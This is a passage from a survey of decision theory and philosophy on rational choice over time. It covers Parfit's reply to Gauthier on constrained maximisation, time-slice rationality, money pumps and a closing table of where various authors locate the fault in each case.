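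### Parfit's reply

The Self-interest Theory, as Parfit describes it, gives each person one ultimate aim, that their life should go as well as possible for them, and says that people have most reason to do whatever would be best for themselves. Parfit agrees with Gauthier that accepting this aim and always acting on it can be bad for someone. In his example, a man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver is a stranger, and he promises her a large reward if she takes him home. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he was home, paying her would be worse for him, so he knows he wouldn't pay. She can tell, so she leaves him there for the night.

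Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating when people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well. Sauchelli, in *Introduction to the Collection*, contrasts this with direct self-defeat, where successfully following a theory makes things worse. The stranded driver never does anything worse for him than something else he could do. He suffers because of what he is like and because the stranger can see it. Alex, by contrast, loses $3 through the trades themselves, so a defence of the driver's theory doesn't automatically cover Alex.

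Parfit says the driver's theory doesn't fail by its own standard. The theory gives him the aim that his life should go well, and being rational isn't a further aim. If it is bad for him to be someone who never acts against his own interests, then he has most reason to become a different kind of person, if he can. Parfit compares this to the case of a patient whose doctor advises him to move to a healthier climate. If the patient refuses to move and dies, nobody can blame the doctor's advice.

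This means that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. Parfit argues that this is no reason to reject the theory, because any plausible theory has the same implication. In his example, based on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, an armed robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one. Whether or not the man opens it, the robber will probably kill them all so that they can't identify his car. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children, "So please kill them." Threats are now useless, and the robber can only flee. It is clearly rational for the man to take the drug, even though it makes him act irrationally.

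A writer called Kate is a more ordinary example. She cares so much about her books that she sometimes works until she collapses, and is then depressed for a while. If she cared less, she would avoid this but find her work boring, which would be worse. Suppose that whatever makes Kate happiest is best for her. Then she acts against her own interests when she overworks, even though the desire that makes her overwork is the best one for her to have. Kate can admit that these acts are irrational and say that she is still better off with the desire that causes them.

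### Bombs, coconuts and useful dispositions

In his earlier work, Gauthier claimed that an action is rational if it comes from a disposition that is rational to have. Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* tests this claim on the man who took the drug. Gauthier had replied that the man's mad behaviour was useful because it convinced the robber that threats wouldn't work. Parfit therefore changes the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows its effects, and nothing the man does afterwards makes any difference. The man beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Since his state of mind is still saving his life, Gauthier's claim implies that these acts are rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

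In his other example, two people are on a desert island. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The victim makes himself someone who ignores threats, which is a sensible precaution because each can read the other. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Should the victim ignore this threat too?

Gauthier at first said that the victim should refuse to hand over the coconut, because it had been rational to acquire the disposition to refuse. He later said that an agent should act on a disposition only if it still has reason to believe that acquiring it made its life go better. This seems to let the victim hand over the coconut, since the disposition is about to kill him, but not if it saved his life a year ago. In that case the disposition has on balance made his life better, so on this view he should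 still refuse, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

The same difficulty affects Gauthier's farmer in the tenth harvest. He is supposed to return the help at a loss because his policy has brought him 56 instead of 50, and Parfit's question is again why gains he has already received should give him a reason to bear a cost now.

Gauthier could say instead that an agent should act on a disposition only while having it is in the agent's interests. The victim can then give up the coconut. But the farmer can also break his word, because being trustworthy benefits him only until his neighbour has helped. After that, he would do better to lose the disposition, "even if only for just long enough to break" his promise, as Parfit puts it. This is the reversion problem again. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) credits Mark Vorobej with a matching argument about nuclear deterrence,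 and thinks Gauthier can't answer it.

Parfit also objects to inferring that a theory is true from the fact that it would be useful to accept it. In Gauthier's original argument, a self-interested person would do better by adopting Gauthier's theory, so the Self-interest Theory itself recommends adopting it. Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with the objection that if the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two conflict, and if the Self-interest Theory is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends.

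Gauthier later dropped this argument, but Parfit thinks the underlying problem remains. Evidence for a belief is one kind of reason to hold it, and a reward for holding it is another. If a demon rewarded everyone who believed that rational people must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie, we would all have a good reason to get ourselves to believe this, but it would still be false. Gauthier himself accepted that such rewards wouldn't make false beliefs about rationality true.

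### The premise on which they divide

Both philosophers think the farmer would do better as someone who returns help, and that he should become such a person if he can. Gauthier notes that his opponent ought to recommend the way of deliberating that Gauthier defends as rational, even though his opponent calls it irrational.

They disagree about whether the farmer's act is rational when he finally helps. For Gauthier, it is rational because it comes from the best way of deliberating. For Parfit, the disposition is what brings the neighbour to the farm, and the act that follows is an unwelcome side effect. We can be glad that someone has the disposition without thinking that every act it leads to is a good idea. (If the act itself were necessary for the benefit, it wouldn't be against the farmer's interests, and there would be no puzzle.)

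Gauthier can object that the farmer can't give a sincere assurance while thinking of his future help as a regrettable side effect. Parfit grants that this may often be true. It would then be useful for the farmer to believe that he will have good reason to help. He might need hypnosis or a drug to acquire this belief, and its usefulness wouldn't show that it was true.

Some of Parfit's examples are stronger objections to Gauthier's older theory than to his 1994 one. The 1994 theory is about ways of deliberating, and a man who burns his manuscripts because he wants to keep them is hardly deliberating, so Gauthier could exclude acts of this kind. The man with the coconut is harder to exclude, because he is thinking clearly and knows that refusing will kill him.

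Step 4 of Gauthier's argument still needs support, and he defends it as he did in the toxin puzzle, by saying that a theory is better if rational deliberation doesn't defeat its own purpose. Parfit doesn't see why that would make a theory better. A demon could also reward people for drawing bad conclusions from evidence. If we defined good reasoning as whatever reasoning benefits the reasoner, it would never leave people worse off, but nobody would think this definition an improvement. So the basic disagreement is about whether a theory of rational action is better if the people who follow it do better.

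### Is doing better a sign of rationality?

Verbeek finds in both Gauthier and McClennen the view that a way of choosing is rational if and only if it brings success. Following McClennen, he calls this pragmatic foundationalism. When chance is involved, the view can't be right if success means actual results. Someone who turns down $1 for a one in ten chance of $100 will probably get nothing, but that wouldn't show that the choice was foolish. At most, success could mean expected success.

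Verbeek thinks the test also has a problem when chance plays no part, because it needs a best outcome to measure success against. His example is an agent that tries to minimise its greatest possible regret. The agent has no idea how likely three events are, and for each event it compares what a lottery would pay with the most it could have got from the other lotteries.

| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Greatest regret with all three available | Greatest regret with only red and blue |
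|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $5 | $2 | $10 | 8 | 8 |
| Green | $10 | $5 | $1 | 9 | not available |
| Blue | $0 | $10 | $4 | 10 | 6 |

The agent can take the green lottery now, or go on and choose between red and blue. At the start, it ranks red first and blue last. If it goes on, it can no longer take green, and it now prefers blue to red. A resolute agent gets red, a sophisticated one gets green and a naive one gets blue. The rankings alone don't determine which of them succeeded, because red is above blue in the first ranking and below it in the second. Verbeek argues that we need to know more about the situation, and that each of the three ways of planning can be rational in some situations.

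Verbeek also describes an objection from the philosopher David Velleman. If we choose a decision procedure because it will bring success, we are already making a practical choice, and we need a decision procedure to make it. Velleman concludes that the argument is circular. Verbeek is less sure, because someone who thinks success is the only ground for accepting a procedure won't feel the need for further justification.

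But Verbeek rejects Gauthier's attempt to separate action from belief, because he thinks Gauthier compared the wrong things. An action aims at making one's life go better, and a belief aims at truth, so we should ask whether someone could see that ignoring the evidence would give them more true beliefs. They couldn't, because seeing this would itself be evidence, which any good method of inquiry would take into account. Beliefs and actions are therefore alike where Gauthier said they differed, and Verbeek concludes that success is neither necessary nor sufficient for a procedure to be rational.

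He keeps a weaker condition, that nobody should follow a procedure they have good reason to think will fail. This condition partly supports both sides. The farmer has good reason to think that straightforward maximising will leave him with 5. The woman in the toxin puzzle, once she has her million, has good reason to think that drinking will only make her ill.

Even if success were the right test, Gauthier would have to show that constrained maximisers pass it. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, disputes Gauthier's general argument that constrained maximisers do better when everyone's character is visible. One of his examples is a prisoner's dilemma for three people. Each can confess or stay silent, and whatever the others do, each does better by confessing. Two of them, Row and Column, are constrained maximisers, and the third, Level, is a straightforward maximiser.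 Everyone gets 2 if all three confess. If Row and Column stay silent while Level confesses, they get 3 each, so they stay silent.

Level benefits from their silence and from his own confession. He would do worse as a constrained maximiser, because he would then stay silent too. Row would also do worse if he were sure to confess. Column could then expect only 1 from being the only one to stay silent, so Column would confess as well and Row would get 2 instead of 3. Constraint therefore benefits people whose co-operation the others need, but not someone they can manage without. The example doesn't affect the harvest case, which has only two people and in which the neighbour won't come unless the farmer will help. Sobel also notes that Gauthier's argument treats other people's dispositions as fixed, although they may depend on the agent's own.

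### Did the agents have the same options?

We can learn little about how well two agents chose by comparing their winnings unless they had the same options. The trustworthy farmer could give a sincere assurance, and on Gauthier's account the straightforward maximiser could not. Once both farmers have received help, their options are the same, and the maximiser gets 10 by staying at home while the trustworthy farmer gets 8. Counting the winnings can't settle which farmer to favour, because people disagree about whether to compare whole courses of action, which favours the trustworthy farmer, or choices made in the same position, which favours the maximiser.

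The comparison is more telling when the agent has carried out a dominated plan. Alex could have refused all the dealer's offers. Rory could have gambled without paying for a contract, and the buyer who paid $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's sale could have refused both offers. Someone else given the same offers could have kept the money without needing anyone to reward them for their character. Parfit's explanation that the world sometimes rewards irrational people is therefore much less convincing here than it is for the farmer.

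This doesn't show which part of the agent to blame. MacIntosh thinks that Gauthier and his critics all make the mistake of assuming that an agent's preferences are fixed. In his view, agents should replace their preferences when they would do better, by the standard of their current preferences, with different ones, and the fault lies in failing to do so.

Sobel rejects this. Suppose that only people who don't want wealth become wealthy. Someone who knew this could still want wealth for what it is and what it makes possible, and Sobel sees nothing irrational in that. In his view, a preference is rational if it would survive full reflection on the thing preferred, leaving aside the effects of having the preference. This applies Parfit's distinction between useful and true beliefs to preferences.

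Andreou proposes assessing acts and ways of deliberating together, so that neither settles the verdict on the other. This avoids both Gauthier's commitment to approving whatever the best procedure supports and judging each act as if the procedure behind it didn't matter. But it leaves the difficult cases open, since we still have to decide how much the procedure's usefulness should count once the agent has the money and must choose whether to drink the toxin.

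She makes a more definite proposal about cyclic preferences. In a chapter that Sauchelli summarises, she argues that if options can form a circle in which each is better than the one before, good reasoning has to use "leagues" and aim for an option that is good enough. The self-torturer could then stop in the league of settings he finds acceptable. On this view, the fault lies in the rule of always moving to the better of two options.

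### What if only moments can be rational?

The philosopher Brian Hedden rejects the assumption that there is one agent whose choices have to fit together. In *Time-slice rationality*, he argues that, as far as rationality goes, the relation between one person at two times is not importantly different from the relation between two people. In his view, only time-slices, or people as they are at one moment, are fundamentally rational or irrational. Strotz's family of brothers and Rabinowicz's married couple suggest the same view.

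On this view, a person can plan one thing and do another without being irrational at any point. Hedden (2015), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, compares such cases to plays in which the hero can foresee that his own desires will ruin him, though his ruin needn't show that he was irrational.

An agent can still be irrational on this view. Alex has all three of his preferences at once, so anyone who thinks that cyclic preferences are irrational can criticise him for what he prefers at a single moment. A review of Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* discusses Carrie, a student who wants to finish her degree and knows what it takes, but keeps wavering. Hedden agrees that she is irrational, but he explains this by what she believes and wants at particular moments, without requiring her attitudes to stay stable.

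Cases in which each moment looks fine are harder to explain. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* opens with someone who trades a banana for an apple, then trades back, and ends up worse off. This seems irrational, but it isn't obvious which requirement on a single moment the person has broken. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that we need at least one requirement that covers a stretch of time, namely to fill in the details of partial plans. For example, someone who has decided to spend August in Italy must eventually work out how to travel there.

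In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni defends the time-slice view and worries that people overestimate the power of their intentions. Someone who only intends to do something could still decide otherwise, so they may accept the disadvantages of following through without having gained the benefits of a real commitment. This is a reasonable warning for a farmer whose neighbour can't tell whether he will help, but it has less force if the neighbour can tell, as Gauthier assumes.

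The time-slice view works best when the ranking changes, because the viewer wants different things before and after the first episode. The farmer's time-slices, however, all prefer exchanging help to harvesting alone. Even if none of them makes a mistake, they would all have preferred to get 8.

### Judging a person's choices by their own lights

*Rational choice* starts from a different question, which is what we could say to an irrational person that would give them a reason to change. Its answer is the test that the self-torturer and Alex seemed to fail. The test covers any decision tree T in which the outcome depends only on the person's own choices. Let C(T\*) be the outcomes they would accept if they could pick directly from everything in the tree, and let C\*(T) be the outcomes they might reach by choosing step by step. The person is rational if and only if, for every such tree,

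C\*(T) ⊆ C(T\*)

which means that every outcome they might reach is one they would have accepted at the start. Someone who fails this test, and looks ahead, has a reason to pay to have their own choices taken out of their hands.

For example, a party guest given a choice of none, one or two glasses of wine would choose one, but she takes the larger amount whenever she has only two options. The host offers her a glass, and will offer a second if she accepts. She will end up with no wine or two glasses, never the one she wanted. Changing her answer to the first offer wouldn't get her one glass, so even by her own standards, the fault lies in her tastes.

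Alex may be able to defend himself. In the version of the money pump where the dealer makes three offers whatever happens, he reasoned back from the end and accepted all three. He could instead consider every outcome he can still reach. Suppose he would be content with any of them except C and $97. If he accepts the first offer, he might end up with that outcome. If he refuses, he can make at most two trades and will avoid it, so he refuses. *Rational choice* finds nothing wrong with this reasoning, and suggests that the loss comes from combining cyclic preferences with the habit of comparing options two at a time. If so, the pump doesn't prove that his preferences are irrational. But this defence depends on which outcomes he would accept from a longer list, which his preferences between pairs don't determine.

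The test is less informative about the farmer, because his result also depends on his neighbour's prediction. The table lists the main diagnoses for him and the other cases.

| Case | Assumption that fails | How the result is worse | Where people put the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulysses, the television viewer | The ranking stays the same | By the ranking held when planning | The naive agent's forecast (Strotz); abandoning a resolution (McClennen, Bratman); nowhere, if each moment was rational (Hedden) |
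| Alex | The ranking is transitive | Dominated plan | His preferences (Gustafsson); not necessarily anywhere (Rabinowicz); comparing options two at a time (*Rational choice*) |
| The self-torturer | The ranking is transitive | He finds it unacceptable | His preferences (Gustafsson); always taking the better of two settings (Tenenbaum and Raffman, Andreou) |
| Abraham | The ranking is complete | Worse than staying at home, by a ranking he always holds | His preferences (Gustafsson); ignoring options he has turned down (Petersen) |
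| Eve | The tree is finite | By her ranking at every time | Her inability to bind herself (Arntzenius and colleagues), an excuse that Meacham questions |
| Rory | The agent maximises expected utility | Dominated plan, if someone offers the contract | His preferences (Hammond); separability (Machina, McClennen) |
| The farmer, the toxin puzzle | Nothing earlier depends on expectations about later choices | By the agent's ranking at every time | The rule (Gauthier); circumstances that reward irrationality (Parfit); keeping the same preferences (MacIntosh) |
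| The government and inflation | Nothing earlier depends on expectations about later choices | By a fixed standard that everyone accepts | The lack of a binding rule (Kydland and Prescott); also the public's failure to act as a team (Stokey) |
| The buyer of the boxes | No prediction has fixed the payoffs | Dominated plan, if he pays to cancel the sale | Causal decision theory (Oesterheld and Conitzer); buying before he has reached a stable decision (Schwarz) |
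| The absent-minded driver | The agent knows where it is in the tree | Lower average payoff | A mistaken calculation (Aumann and colleagues); a real conflict between planning and acting (Piccione and Rubinstein) |
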